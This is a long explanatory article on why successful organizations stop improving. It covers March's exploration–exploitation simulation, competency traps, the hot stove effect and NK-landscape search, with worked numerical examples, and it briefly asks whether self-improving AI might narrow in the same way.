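# Why Successful Organizations Stop Improving, and Whether Self-Improving AI Would Too

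## What it means for an organization to lose the ability to improve

Organizational learning is the process by which a firm, a public agency or an army changes how it works in response to its own results. Organizations ordinarily improve this way. Costs fall, errors become rarer, and new members pick up methods that their predecessors worked out. But since the 1980s James March, an organization theorist at Stanford, and several co-authors have argued that organizations that learn well from their results tend to settle on whatever they already do well, and may then stop finding anything better.

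### Routines, and the search for better ones

In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) describe organizations as learning by turning lessons from their history into routines. Routines include rules, procedures, technologies and strategies, as well as the shared beliefs that support them. Routines outlast the people who carry them out, so a new employee can use a lesson without having lived through the events behind it. Members change their routines partly by trial and error, using a routine more often after it meets a target and less often after it misses. They also search a pool of alternatives and adopt a better one when they find it.

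The learning curve is the best-known result on how organizations improve with practice. Researchers who studied aircraft production in the 1930s and during the Second World War found that the labour cost of each airframe fell with the number already built, roughly as C<sub>n</sub> = C<sub>1</sub>n<sup>−a</sup>. Here C<sub>1</sub> is the labour cost of the first airframe, C<sub>n</sub> is that of the nth, and a is a constant, so cost falls by the same percentage each time total output doubles. But the first doubling needs only one more airframe and the tenth needs 512, so the doublings take longer and longer. A firm that only practises one routine will therefore improve more and more slowly, even if each doubling still cuts its costs by the same percentage.

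An organization can also get better at improving. Levitt and March treat learning as a skill that people improve through use and keep using if it brings good results. Researchers on "dynamic capabilities" study the higher-level routines that senior managers create to change lower-level ones (Salvato 2021). A research department or a regular review of product lines would be an example.

Success in running current operations can weaken an organization's ability to reconsider what it does. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) gives the example of an arms manufacturer facing a shrinking American defence budget. Its operating managers may find foreign armies to buy the same weapons, which removes the pressure on the firm to consider making something else.

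### Three meanings of decline

"Losing the ability to improve" can mean plateauing, narrowing or failing to switch, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

On a plateau, improvement slows to a halt. In *Do projects learn across space and time?*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026) examined cost overruns at the Olympic Games from 1960 to 2024, which averaged 159 percent in real terms, and found no sustained reduction. Organizers learned many tactical lessons, but these did not lead to better cost control. A new committee in a new city runs each Games and then disbands, so much of what its members learned is lost for reasons unrelated to success. A plateau can also occur because a routine has reached its limit, so the lack of improvement alone is not enough to identify the cause.

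Narrowing is harder to spot, because performance may still be rising. Charlotte Ren, Louis Mulotte and Jaideep Anand studied aircraft projects that firms around the world launched between 1944 and 2000, alone, with partners or under licence. Ren explains in the Mack Institute's *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know* that firms kept choosing the approach they had done well with before, and so narrowed their options. Some of this is sensible, since firms differ in what they are good at. Ren adds that such firms may overlook better opportunities, which is plausible, but the repetition alone does not establish it.

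A failure to switch becomes visible only when the world changes and skills that suited the old conditions get in the way. Levinthal and March think powerful organizations are especially vulnerable, because a firm strong enough to set its industry's standards can make others adapt to it, and its own people get little practice at adapting. Costs and profits may look best just before the change, so current performance is a poor guide to this kind of decline.

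### Exploration, exploitation and the competency trap

Much of the later literature takes its vocabulary from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). Exploration means trying procedures, products or ideas whose value is not yet known, and exploitation means using and refining what is already known to work. The two compete for the same money and attention. An organization that only explores spends both on experiments but never becomes good at anything it discovers, while one that only exploits can settle permanently into second-best methods.

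Too much exploration and too much exploitation can each reinforce themselves. In what Levinthal and March call the failure trap, a firm drops each new idea before anyone has learned to use it, tries another, and fails again. They regard too much exploitation as the more common problem, and March attributes it to the feedback that managers receive. Improving an existing product usually brings returns soon, fairly reliably, and close to the people who did the work. The returns from basic research are late, uncertain, and more diffuse. Managers who allocate money according to results will therefore tend to favor exploitation.

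Practice widens the gap in competence between the procedure an organization uses and the alternatives. Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which good results with an inferior procedure lead an organization to keep using it, so it never gains enough experience with a superior one to make that one worth using. This can happen because, as March also notes, performance depends on both an activity's potential and the organization's present competence at it.

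Suppose a procedure's yield equals its potential multiplied by the firm's competence at it, where competence ranges from 0 to 1. The old procedure has a potential of 60, and the firm has reached a competence of 0.9 through long practice, so the procedure yields 54. The new procedure has a potential of 100, but the firm starts at a competence of 0.4 and gains 0.1 with each use.

| Use of the new procedure | Competence | Yield | Compared with the old yield of 54 | Running total |
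|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.4 | 40 | −14 | −14 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 50 | −4 | −18 |
| 3rd | 0.6 | 60 | +6 | −12 |
| 4th | 0.7 | 70 | +16 | +4 |

The new procedure yields 14 less than the old one on its first use and 4 less on its second. It yields more from the third use, has made up the earlier losses by the fourth, and yields 100 from the seventh onward. A firm that always uses whichever procedure last yielded more never gets that far, because it tries the new one once, compares 40 with 54, and goes back. Its measurement is correct, since 40 is the true yield at that moment, but its rule ignores what practice would add.

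Levitt and March note that the trap is weaker when the new procedure is much better than the old one, or when people learn the new one quickly. In the example, if the new procedure had a potential above 135, it would beat the old procedure's 54 on its first use, and the firm would switch at once. If competence rose by 0.2 with each use, the second use would already yield 60. The danger is greatest for moderate improvements that take some patience, and it grows when managers choose quickly between procedures based on early results.

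Competency traps are difficult to prove in real cases. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as familiar examples of arrangements that may be far from the best available. Showing that either is a competency trap would require knowing how well the alternative would have performed after comparable practice, and the historical record rarely contains that information.

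More exploration is not always the remedy. In *Cautious Exploitation*, Levinthal and Schliesmann (2025) point out that a firm can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good option after a run of bad luck. In their main simulation, firms chose repeatedly among 100 options with uncertain payoffs. The best performers revised their beliefs slowly and always picked the option they currently believed to be best. They earned about 21 percent less than a firm that always chose the best option, while firms with the worst combination of settings earned about 44 percent less. The best performers were more prone to get stuck on inferior options, but made up for it by holding on to good ones. When a single trial revealed an option's true value, a moderate amount of deliberate exploration did best, which is closer to the usual advice. The options did not improve with practice, so the simulation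 does not test the competency trap, which depends on such improvement. Levinthal and Schliesmann also distinguish that trap from a local peak, an arrangement that no single small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere.

### Neglect of the long run, the wider system and failures

Levinthal and March use "myopia" for three tendencies that learning encourages. The table shows one of them, neglect of the long run. A manager who expects to change jobs after three uses of the new procedure would have 12 less to show by then if they switched. When decision makers change jobs often, distant returns therefore count for less in their decisions, even if everyone understands the figures.

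Firms neglect the wider system because the one that experiments bears the expense and the risk, while others can copy whatever works. Each firm may do best by waiting for another to experiment, but if they all wait, there is nothing to copy. Levinthal and March add that the economy may benefit when an over-specialized firm dies and a new one replaces it. An organization's decline therefore need not mean that the wider system is declining.

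Competent people fail less often, so their organizations see fewer failures. Organizations then promote the people with the best records, some of whom were lucky, and these people tend to overestimate their control over events. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, looked for this overconfidence in a sample of US bank mergers. The more highly managers rated their previous acquisitions, the worse the next merger performed, and the relationship grew stronger as managers gained experience.

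The role of experience is the more telling part of the result, because chance does not readily explain why more experience should make the mismatch worse. Chance alone does explain why ordinary outcomes tend to follow exceptional ones, as Zollo acknowledges. The effect was smaller where past acquisitions had been more varied and where managers had systematically recorded what they learned. Levinthal and March suggest that overconfidence may even be useful, because it leads people to take risks they would otherwise decline and so keeps some exploration going.

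### The hot stove effect

Bad luck can also end a search. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit even on a cold one. Suppose a firm tries a new supplier, the first delivery arrives late, and the firm stops ordering. If the supplier is in fact reliable, the firm will not find out. If a poor supplier happens to start well, the firm keeps ordering and soon discovers the truth. Underestimates therefore go uncorrected, especially for risky and novel options, and an organization can end up looking timid although none of its members is especially averse to risk.

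*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that this happens even if people only sample a disappointing option less, rather than avoid it entirely. Suppose an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of one. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive, but only once more if it was negative. The learner's expected final average is −0.141, and about 59 percent of such learners end with a negative average. This happens because the additional trials dilute a positive first average more than a negative one. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected one-sixth after ten more trials, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected minus two-thirds after one.

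The bias fades as observations accumulate. Learners who adjust optimally for sample size avoid it on average, although in the standard case most of them still underestimate the option. Denrell cites good experimental support for the effect in individuals and a field study of risk-taking by executives, so the evidence is stronger for individuals than for whole organizations.

The hot stove effect requires an unlucky start, but it can occur even when people have had equal practice with every option. The competency trap can occur even when every trial gives an accurate reading. Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning offers some protection against the hot stove effect because people keep trying risky and new options, though they also stay longer with bad ones.

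### When managers see the better option and decline it

Decision makers caught in a competency trap or by the hot stove effect do not know what they are missing. But managers facing what the management scholar Clayton Christensen called the innovator's dilemma may see that a new product has a future and still have reasons to decline it. For instance, their best customers may not want it yet.

A related reason offered by economists is that an established firm may not want to make its own products obsolete. In the invented example, a firm that moves from 54 to 100 gains 46, while a newcomer with no sales to lose gains the full 100. Levinthal and March distinguish their own explanation from this one, arguing that firms favor exploitation because its results come sooner and are easier to interpret, whether or not the firms have anything to protect.

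A competency trap and the innovator's dilemma can easily occur together, but one way to tell them apart is to ask how managers would respond to an accurate forecast. The forecast would give a firm in a competency trap reason to switch, while a firm in the innovator's dilemma might believe it and still not change. Histories of failed firms therefore need to establish what managers knew at the time.

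People ask the same question about AI because some AI systems also build on what has worked before. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes giving AI programming agents an organization's proven procedures, but warns that extensive use of those procedures may lead to the competency trap. If success narrows such systems as it appears to narrow some firms, that would be a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, a hypothesized process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate.

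## March's model of an organization that learns from its own members

In a simulation from March's 1991 paper, an organization stops learning because its members come to agree with one another. It never compares what its procedures currently yield, which is how organizations fall into competency traps. What happens after it stops learning depends on whether the world around it stays the same.

### How the simulation works

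Reality in the simulation is a list of 30 dimensions, each set to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Fifty members each hold a belief about every dimension: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. These beliefs start at random, so on average a third are right, a third are wrong and a third are 0. The organization also has a code, which stands for the beliefs in its rules, procedures and training. The code starts at 0 on every dimension.

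Two things then happen in every period:

1. The program finds the members who are right on more dimensions than the code, and on each dimension it compares the code with the majority view in this superior group. If the two differ, the code takes the majority view with probability 1 − (1 − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>k</sup>, where k is the number of members by which the majority leads.
2. Wherever the code holds 1 or −1 and a member believes something else, the member adopts the code's value with probability p<sub>1</sub>. March calls this socialization.

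This definition of k comes from *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* by Rodan (2005), who worked from March's own program. March's text instead defines k as the number of people in the superior group who differ from the code minus the number who do not. The two definitions give the same value unless the code or someone in the group has no opinion.

Suppose the true value of one dimension is 1, p<sub>1</sub> is 0.1 and p<sub>2</sub> is 0.5. In the first period, almost every member counts as better informed than the blank code. By chance, 18 members hold −1, 16 hold 1 and 16 have no opinion. −1 is wrong but leads by two, so the code adopts it with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 75 percent. If it does, each of the other 32 members has a 10 percent chance of switching to −1, and about three do.

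In the second period fewer members beat the code, and those who do are more likely than others to be right on any given dimension. Suppose eight do, six holding 1, the right answer, and two holding −1. The right answer now leads by four, so the code switches to it with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 94 percent. From the second period on, members drift toward the right answer at the same slow rate.

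If p<sub>1</sub> had been 0.9, about 29 of the 32 members would have switched to −1 in the first period. On average, fewer than one of the six who held the right answer would still have held it in the second period. The code would then probably have kept the wrong answer, and once every member shared it, no one could have corrected it.

### Agreement ends learning

March ran each version of the simulation 80 times. The members and the code always ended up with identical beliefs, some of which were wrong. After that nothing could change, because members learn only when the code's beliefs differ from theirs, and the code changes only when some members' beliefs are more accurate than its own.

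Faster socialization brought agreement sooner but left the organization with less knowledge. A member usually gains by adopting the code's beliefs, because the code is more accurate than the average member's beliefs. But the organization can then learn nothing new from that member. The organization ended up with the most knowledge when members adopted the code slowly and the code responded quickly to the best-informed members.

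A mixture of fast learners (p<sub>1</sub> = 0.9) and slow learners (p<sub>1</sub> = 0.1) ended with more knowledge than a uniform group with the same average rate. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018) rebuilt the simulation in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* and ran each version 10,000 times. The code ended up right on more than 80 percent of dimensions when about seven-eighths of the members were slow learners, compared with about 70 percent when seven-eighths were fast learners.

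Fast learners get most of the benefit from variety that comes mostly from slow learners. March points out that people therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly when others learn fast. If members can choose how fast they learn, the organization may end up with too few slow learners, even if every member wants it to know more.

### Why it can help to replace people who know more with people who know less

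Staff turnover is another source of variety. In this version of the simulation, each member leaves with probability p<sub>3</sub> in each period and is replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. Average knowledge among the members falls, because recruits know less than the people they replace. But March found that after 20 periods, moderate turnover had improved the code if socialization was fast. Most of what long-serving members know is already in the code, so a recruit is more likely to be right about something the code has wrong.

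When socialization was slow, staff turnover made the code worse. The members were already varied enough, and many left before they had learned much.

Rodan found that the best turnover rate in an unchanging world was only about 1 percent per period, or one departure every two periods in an organization of 50. At rates above about 3 percent, fast socialization helped, because newcomers kept bringing in variety and had to learn the code quickly to be useful. A period has no fixed length, so a company cannot use these figures to decide what share of its staff to replace each year.

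Evidence from a real firm supports the value of staff turnover but suggests a different explanation. *Corporate Hierarchy and Organizational Learning* applies March's model to 24 years of Motorola's staff directories and patents. Departures mattered more than arrivals for inventions that combined technologies in new ways, and departures from the corporate staff mattered most. In the simulation, a departure helps only because the replacement has different beliefs, whereas departures at Motorola seem to have helped by breaking up established habits. The study covers only one company, and people do not leave a real firm at random, as they do in a simulation.

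### A changing world turns the plateau into a decline

So far reality has stayed fixed, so an organization that stops learning keeps what it knows. March then let each of the 30 dimensions of reality flip with a probability of 0.02 in each period, so that about three changed every five periods. Both learning rates were 0.5. When nobody left, the code's knowledge rose to a moderate level, fell to the level chance would produce, and then fluctuated around it. When each member had a 0.1 probability of leaving in each period, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level.

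As beliefs converge, the organization corrects fewer errors each period, and once everyone agrees it corrects none. Reality keeps changing at the same rate, so the decline begins before agreement is complete, when new errors start to appear faster than the organization corrects old ones.

The speed of the final decline can be calculated from Rodan's score for knowledge, which is the number of right beliefs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of dimensions. Each flip turns a point gained into a point lost or the reverse, so with a flip probability of 0.02, the expected score of a fixed set of beliefs shrinks by 4 percent per period and halves about every 17 periods. Random guessing scores 0 on this scale, which probably explains why March's graph falls to 0. March's text, however, describes knowledge as the proportion of reality that the code has right, and by that measure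 random guessing would score one half.

An organization that stops learning therefore plateaus in a fixed world and declines in a changing one. The internal failure is the same in both cases, but it does not show in performance until the world changes.

The recruits in March's simulation have random beliefs, and he notes that staff turnover would help the organization much less if it hired people who already agreed with its code. He also notes that members do best if they stay while others come and go, which gives them a reason to seek job security for themselves and limit it for others.

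### What changes if members can test their beliefs

Members of the simulated organization never observe reality. It affects them only through the program's choice of a superior group, which identifies the better-informed members but not which of their beliefs are right. Once everyone agrees, there is no superior group, so even a very large change in the world produces no signal that anyone could act on.

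Real organizations do receive such signals. A firm whose products no longer suit its customers will see its sales drop, even if every manager agrees about what customers want. The managers may misread the cause, but some will probably start to doubt the shared view. The fall all the way to chance therefore depends on the unrealistic assumption that organizations receive no such signals. Convergence depends less on that assumption, since people who work together can come to think alike even when they can see their results.

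Rodan shows that the collapse can be prevented if members sometimes replace one of their beliefs with a random guess. They still do not observe reality, but a few guesses turn out to be right, and the code can then copy the members who made them. In a changing world with no staff turnover, this free experimentation could sustain learning. In a fixed world, some experimentation helped, but too much destroyed knowledge the organization already had.

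Restricting experimentation removed most of its benefit. One rule allowed members to experiment only on matters where the code had no position, as a firm might allow trials only in areas without an established policy. Under this rule, knowledge stayed below 10 percent in a changing world, even when socialization was slow. The rule prevented the organization from retesting beliefs that had gone out of date. When members could experiment only where they personally had no opinion, knowledge reached only about 12 percent.

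How much the organization learns also depends on whom the code copies. In some periods, Rodan let the code learn from the longest-serving members instead of the best informed. In a fixed world, long-serving members also tended to know more, so this reduced learning only slightly unless seniority became the only criterion. In a changing world, the more often the code learned from members chosen by seniority, the less the organization learned. Learning also declined when selection gave more weight to a member's past record and less to recent performance. These results come closest to showing how success can do harm, since an organization may give the most influence to people whose beliefs were right before the world changed.

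### Semi-isolated groups

An organization can also preserve variety by limiting who learns from whom. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, removed the code and let members copy better-performing colleagues. They put members in groups of seven and varied the share of links that ran between groups. They also made the problem harder by dividing 100 dimensions into blocks of five and giving credit for a block only if all five beliefs were right.

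The organization did best when about 10 percent of the links crossed group boundaries. When many more links did, ideas spread fast and the members soon agreed on a worse answer. The groups kept their different ideas when there were almost no links between them, but they could not combine those ideas. Isolated groups scored close to 0 out of 100, and an organization in which everyone was linked to everyone else scored about 37.

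The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), reports that the advantage of moderate linking holds across a wide range of problem difficulty, environmental change and staff turnover. When the environment doesn't change, the semi-isolated groups still eventually converge, but on a better answer because they take longer to reach it.

### When slow learning does harm

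Chanda and colleagues found that the advantage of slow learners depends on what members know at the start. March's members begin with as many right beliefs as wrong ones. When they replaced 15 percent of each member's beliefs with wrong ones, about 28 percent were right and 43 percent wrong. Organizations with mostly slow learners then ended at about 17 percent, and those with mostly fast learners at about 35 percent. The advantage reversed once starting knowledge was roughly 10 percent below March's level.

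The majority rule causes this. When wrong beliefs outnumber right ones even moderately, nearly every early majority is wrong. By the second period the code was wrong on about 84 percent of dimensions, compared with about 40 percent in the standard simulation. Slow learners then spent a long time replacing their correct beliefs with the code's wrong ones. Fast learners adopted the code's errors at once, but they also adopted its first corrections quickly and soon stopped passing errors back to it. Variety helps only if the organization can identify which beliefs are right, and a majority vote among badly informed people often fails to do that.

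Chanda and colleagues also dispute the common reading of March's paper, which many researchers cite for the idea that a balance between exploration and exploitation is best. In the rebuilt simulation, when members started with March's level of knowledge, having more slow learners was always better over the range tested. When members started with much less knowledge, having more fast learners was better. The argument for balance therefore rests more on March's reasoning about organizations than on these results.

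March's program also contained steps that the published description left out. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating Agent-Based Models*, examine the differences and recommend that researchers rebuild a simulation from its description before consulting the original program. March's main results still hold. Chanda and colleagues worked from the description and obtained only slightly different figures for the fixed world. Rodan started from the program and also found that knowledge in a changing world falls to zero without staff turnover or experiments.

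### Whether more change calls for more exploration

March's results seem to imply that organizations in fast-changing industries should explore more. Posen and Levinthal tested this in *Chasing a Moving Target* (2012) with a different simulation. A single decision maker repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown chances of success. It sees the outcome of each choice and estimates an option's chance of success, q, as the average of that option's results so far. It chooses each option with a probability proportional to e<sup>10q/τ</sup>, where a higher τ means more exploration. With τ at 0.5, for example, it is about seven times as likely to choose an option it rates at 0.8 as one it rates at 0.7.

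In a stable world, moderate exploration (τ of about 0.56) earned the most over 500 periods. Posen and Levinthal then added shocks, each of which gave about half the options a new probability of success. The best level of exploration rose when shocks were rare, then fell over most of the range as they became more frequent. Change makes old knowledge obsolete, which is a reason to explore, but it also shortens the useful life of new discoveries. March tested only one rate of change, 2 percent, so he could not have found this pattern.

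This qualifies the advice to explore more, but the danger in March's simulation remains. Even the most exploitative organization in Posen and Levinthal's version sees its own results, so a run of failures can push it to try something else. In March's simulation, once the members agree, no such feedback prompts them to change. Deciding whether to explore at all is also more urgent than deciding whether to explore moderately or heavily.

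Chanda and colleagues reach a different conclusion about turbulence. In their simulation, organizations with mostly slow learners did better at every rate of change they tried, as long as members started with March's level of knowledge. They attribute the disagreement to a single decision maker having no colleagues whose differing beliefs it could use. Their runs were also much shorter, at only 20 periods. They note that over longer runs, no mixture of fast and slow learners did much better than acting at random. Slow learning delays the decline, but preventing it requires a continuing supply of new beliefs.

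### Competition to come first

March's other simulation models competition between organizations. Each organization's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution. If an organization and its N rivals all draw from the same distribution, its chance of coming first is 1/(N + 1). March then examines how learning changes this chance by altering the organization's average performance and its variability.

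Learning often raises average performance and reduces variability, because standard methods prevent both disasters and lucky successes. Suppose ordinary firms have an average performance of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while one firm has learned from experience to reach an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Its chances of coming first would be as follows.

| Number of ordinary rivals | Chance for an ordinary firm in its place | Chance for the more reliable firm |
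|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.60% |

A higher average always improves a firm's chance of beating a single rival, however much results vary. With 100 rivals, at least one is likely to have an exceptionally good result, which the more reliable firm seldom beats. March shows that the average matters less as the number of rivals grows, with its effect approaching zero.

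Whether learning helps an organization come first depends on how it affects the organization's best results. If experience eliminates only the worst results, the chance of coming first stays the same. A clearly superior new technology can raise average performance and also make results more variable, because its users have not yet mastered it. Several independent projects may produce a winner more often than one well-coordinated project, even if they do worse on average. The model does not show how often learning eliminates the best results in practice.

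Competition can also revive exploration. Organizations with below-average ability have little chance of winning by being reliable, so they may accept worse average results for a better chance of an exceptional one. If enough of them do this, more capable rivals have to take risks too. March sees this as counteracting the tendency of experience to drive out exploration. The effect is strongest where rewards go mainly to the top performers, while reliable firms have the advantage where survival depends on not coming last.

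## Search on a rugged landscape: the NK model

Unlike the members of March's simulated organization, a firm in the NK model knows exactly how well each design it tries performs. It can still stop improving because the effect of one decision depends on others, so a change that would help as part of a new design can hurt performance when made alone.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed the NK model in the 1980s to study evolution. *The evolution of Wright's (1932) adaptive field to contemporary interpretations and uses* (Gerrits and Marks, 2014) traces the idea behind it to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who pictured evolution as a climb across a landscape where height stands for fitness. Daniel Levinthal, March's co-author on the myopia of learning, brought the model into management research in 1997.

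### How the model works

A firm makes N decisions, each with two possible settings, 0 and 1, so it has 2<sup>N</sup> possible designs. Each decision contributes a value that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other decisions. The firm's performance, or fitness, is the average of these contributions:

F = (f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>N</sub>) / N

The program usually draws each decision's contribution at random between 0 and 1, with a separate draw for each combination of the settings that affect it. A firm that searches locally changes one decision at a time and keeps the change only if fitness rises.

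A hypothetical furniture maker has N = 3 decisions and K = 2, so each decision's contribution depends on all three settings. The firm can produce to order (0) or for stock (1), employ craftsmen (0) or machine operators (1), and sell through its own showrooms (0) or chain stores (1).

| Design | Production, staff, sales | Contributions | Fitness | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | to order, craftsmen, showrooms | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | lower peak |
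| 100 | for stock, craftsmen, showrooms | 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| 010 | to order, machines, showrooms | 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| 001 | to order, craftsmen, chain stores | 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.4 | |
| 110 | for stock, machines, showrooms | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| 101 | for stock, craftsmen, chain stores | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.7 | |
| 011 | to order, machines, chain stores | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1 | |
| 111 | for stock, machines, chain stores | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | higher peak |

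Suppose the firm starts at 110, with a fitness of 0.2. It tries producing to order, which raises fitness to 0.5, and then craftsmen, which raises it to 0.6 at 000. It keeps both changes. From there, producing for stock would give 0.3, machines 0.5 and chain stores 0.4. Any single change would lower fitness, so the firm stops at 0.6. Had it tried chain stores first, it would have gone from 0.2 to 0.8.

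Moving from 000 to chain stores raises the contribution from sales from 0.5 to 0.7, but the other two fall from 0.7 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 0.2, perhaps because craftsmen working to order cannot supply chain stores in bulk. The firm is held back because chain stores improve its overall performance only if it also produces for stock.

### Why interdependence is enough to stop improvement

The firm stops improving because it accepts only improvements and changes one thing at a time. Nobody in it is lazy or protecting a department, and all the measurements are correct. The firm has also not had more practice with one design than another, so this is not a competency trap.

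If K = 0, no decision affects the value of another, so the firm can set each one correctly without considering the rest. Any design other than the best has at least one wrong setting, and correcting it improves the design, so the landscape has only one peak and local search always reaches it.

If K = N − 1, every decision affects every contribution. Changing one decision replaces all N contributions with new random draws, so even neighboring designs have unrelated fitness. A design is a local peak if it has higher fitness than all N of its neighbors. The chance that it is the best of these N + 1 designs is 1/(N + 1), so the average number of peaks is 2<sup>N</sup>/(N + 1). That is 2 for the furniture maker's three decisions and about 93 for ten. For K between 0 and N − 1, neighboring designs have similar but not identical fitness, and the number of peaks generally rises with K.

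These peaks can fall well short of the best design. With ten decisions, K = 9 and contributions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average local peak has a fitness of about 0.65, while the best design typically reaches about 0.78.

Success also makes further improvement harder to find. In the same case, a firm whose design is better than half of all designs can expect five of its ten neighbors to be better, with a 0.1 percent chance that none are. A firm whose design is better than 90 percent of designs can expect one better neighbor, with a 35 percent chance of none. At 99 percent, the chance of none is about 90 percent. Part of this slowdown is harmless, since a firm near the top has less left to gain. It does harm when a much better design exists but the firm can reach it only by going through worse ones.

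### Founding designs and survival

In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997), Levinthal simulated a population of firms that searched in this way while competition eliminated some of them. When the landscape had several peaks, a firm's design at its founding had a lasting effect because it influenced which peak the firm reached.

In the furniture example, a firm that starts at 010 always ends at the lower peak, and one that starts at 101 always ends at the higher one. If firms start with random designs and test single changes in random order, half end at 0.6. A lasting gap between two firms may therefore reflect their starting designs, even if their managers are equally competent.

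Levinthal then examined what happened when the environment changed. Tightly coupled firms, whose decisions interact strongly, failed at high rates. Those that managed a "reorientation", changing many elements together, were much more likely to survive. Loosely coupled firms needed reorientation less because they could adapt effectively through local changes.

Suppose the furniture maker is at 111 when customers start to value made-to-order pieces more, raising the fitness of 000 from 0.6 to 0.9. The firm's fitness is still 0.8 and all its neighbors are still worse, so local search keeps it there, but rivals at 000 now outperform it. To reach 000 one step at a time, the firm would have to accept a fitness of 0.7 and then 0.4 or lower. If K were 0, it could correct each decision separately and gain every time.

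The link between reorientation and survival covers only successful reorientations. It does not show that a struggling firm should attempt one, because an attempt can also leave the firm with a worse design.

### Ways off a local peak

The most direct way to escape a local peak is a long jump, in which a firm changes many decisions at once. From 000, two of the seven other designs are better, so a random jump has a 29 percent chance of finding one of them. The odds are worse on larger landscapes. With ten decisions and K = 9, a local peak is the best of 11 designs, so the next design tried has on average a one in 12 chance of beating it. After n random trials, the chance that the next one beats all the earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). To have an even chance of improving, a firm must therefore make as many new trials as it has already made. In most simulations a firm can evaluate a jump before committing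 to it, but a furniture maker might have to build the factory first.

A firm can avoid jumping blindly by copying a better one. In *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026), simulated firms imitate others only after local search stops finding improvements. But copying a single practice can fail for the same reason that a single change does, so a firm has to copy the right combination. A firm at 000 that copies only the chain stores from 111 falls to 0.4, and one that copies both the chain stores and the machines falls to 0.1.

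Managers can also work from a simplified mental map. Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, gave simulated decision makers a map with fewer dimensions than the real landscape. Even these crude maps were a powerful guide at the start of a search. Suppose the furniture maker's managers consider only where to sell, and know the average fitness of each option. Designs with chain stores average 0.5, and those with showrooms average 0.4. If the firm commits to chain stores and then searches locally over its other two decisions, it always reaches 0.8.

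A map that covers only staffing would mislead the managers. Designs with craftsmen average 0.5 and designs with machines average 0.4, so the managers would commit to craftsmen and rule out the best design, which uses machines. Gavetti and Levinthal found that changing the map can itself help a firm adapt, although the firm may lose know-how it built up under the old map.

Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, examined firms that respond to a shifted landscape by splitting into divisions that make decisions independently, then later reuniting them. When interactions among activities were pervasive, these firms performed better in the long run than firms that stayed centralized or stayed divided.

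The furniture maker at 000 can show why. Let sales be one division and production and staffing the other, with each judged only by its own contributions:

1. The sales division switches to chain stores, because its own contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The firm's fitness falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so a central manager would have blocked the move.
2. The production division starts producing for stock, which raises its combined contribution from 0.5 to 1.7. The firm's fitness rises to 0.7.
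3. Switching to machines would lower that division's combined contribution to 1.5, so it refuses. Once the firm reunites, central management sees that the switch would raise fitness to 0.8, and makes it.

The firm has to tolerate a period of worse performance while its divisions work against each other. The outcome also depends on where the firm draws the boundary between them. If sales and production formed one division and staffing the other, neither would change anything, and the firm would stay at 0.6.

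A firm can also change how much its decisions depend on one another. Levinthal and Warglien (1999) argue that reducing interdependence makes behavior stable and predictable, while designs that emphasize it, such as cross-functional teams, lead people to explore more combinations but can make coordination difficult.

### How people search rugged landscapes

Simulated firms stop at local peaks because their programmers gave them a rule that leads there. In *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014) tested whether people follow a similar rule by having them search NK landscapes of varying complexity in a laboratory. Participants searched close to their current design after succeeding and gradually further away after failing. Complexity affected their behavior only indirectly, by changing how often they succeeded.

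Overall, participants explored too much. They tended to stop making local improvements before exhausting them. Levinthal and March consider the opposite error more common in organizations.

In a 2021 follow-up, described in Albert and Billinger's (2024) *Reproducing and Extending Experiments in Behavioral Strategy with Large Language Models*, 69 people designed pictures for an alien with unknown tastes by switching ten symbols on or off. They played 24 trials at each of three levels of complexity (K = 0, 5 and 9) and earned money from every picture they sold. When they searched, they changed an average of 2.36 symbols from their best picture so far. They began by changing about four symbols, then changed fewer, and changed more again toward the end. By the last trial, only about 20 percent were still searching, while the rest kept selling a picture they already had.

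Stopping was often sensible, because each failed experiment lost a sale and few trials remained to recover the loss. To confirm that a picture is a local peak, a player must test all ten neighbors, which takes more than 40 percent of the game. A player who moves on before testing them all may miss an easy improvement, but testing them all leaves less time to search elsewhere.

These experiments weaken the assumption that people search only locally, but exploring is less risky and easier in a laboratory than in a firm. A bad picture loses one sale, and participants need no one else's approval to try it. The finding that success narrows search is probably more relevant to firms than the average amount of exploration, because that average depends on how the game rewards exploring.

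### Language models on the same landscapes

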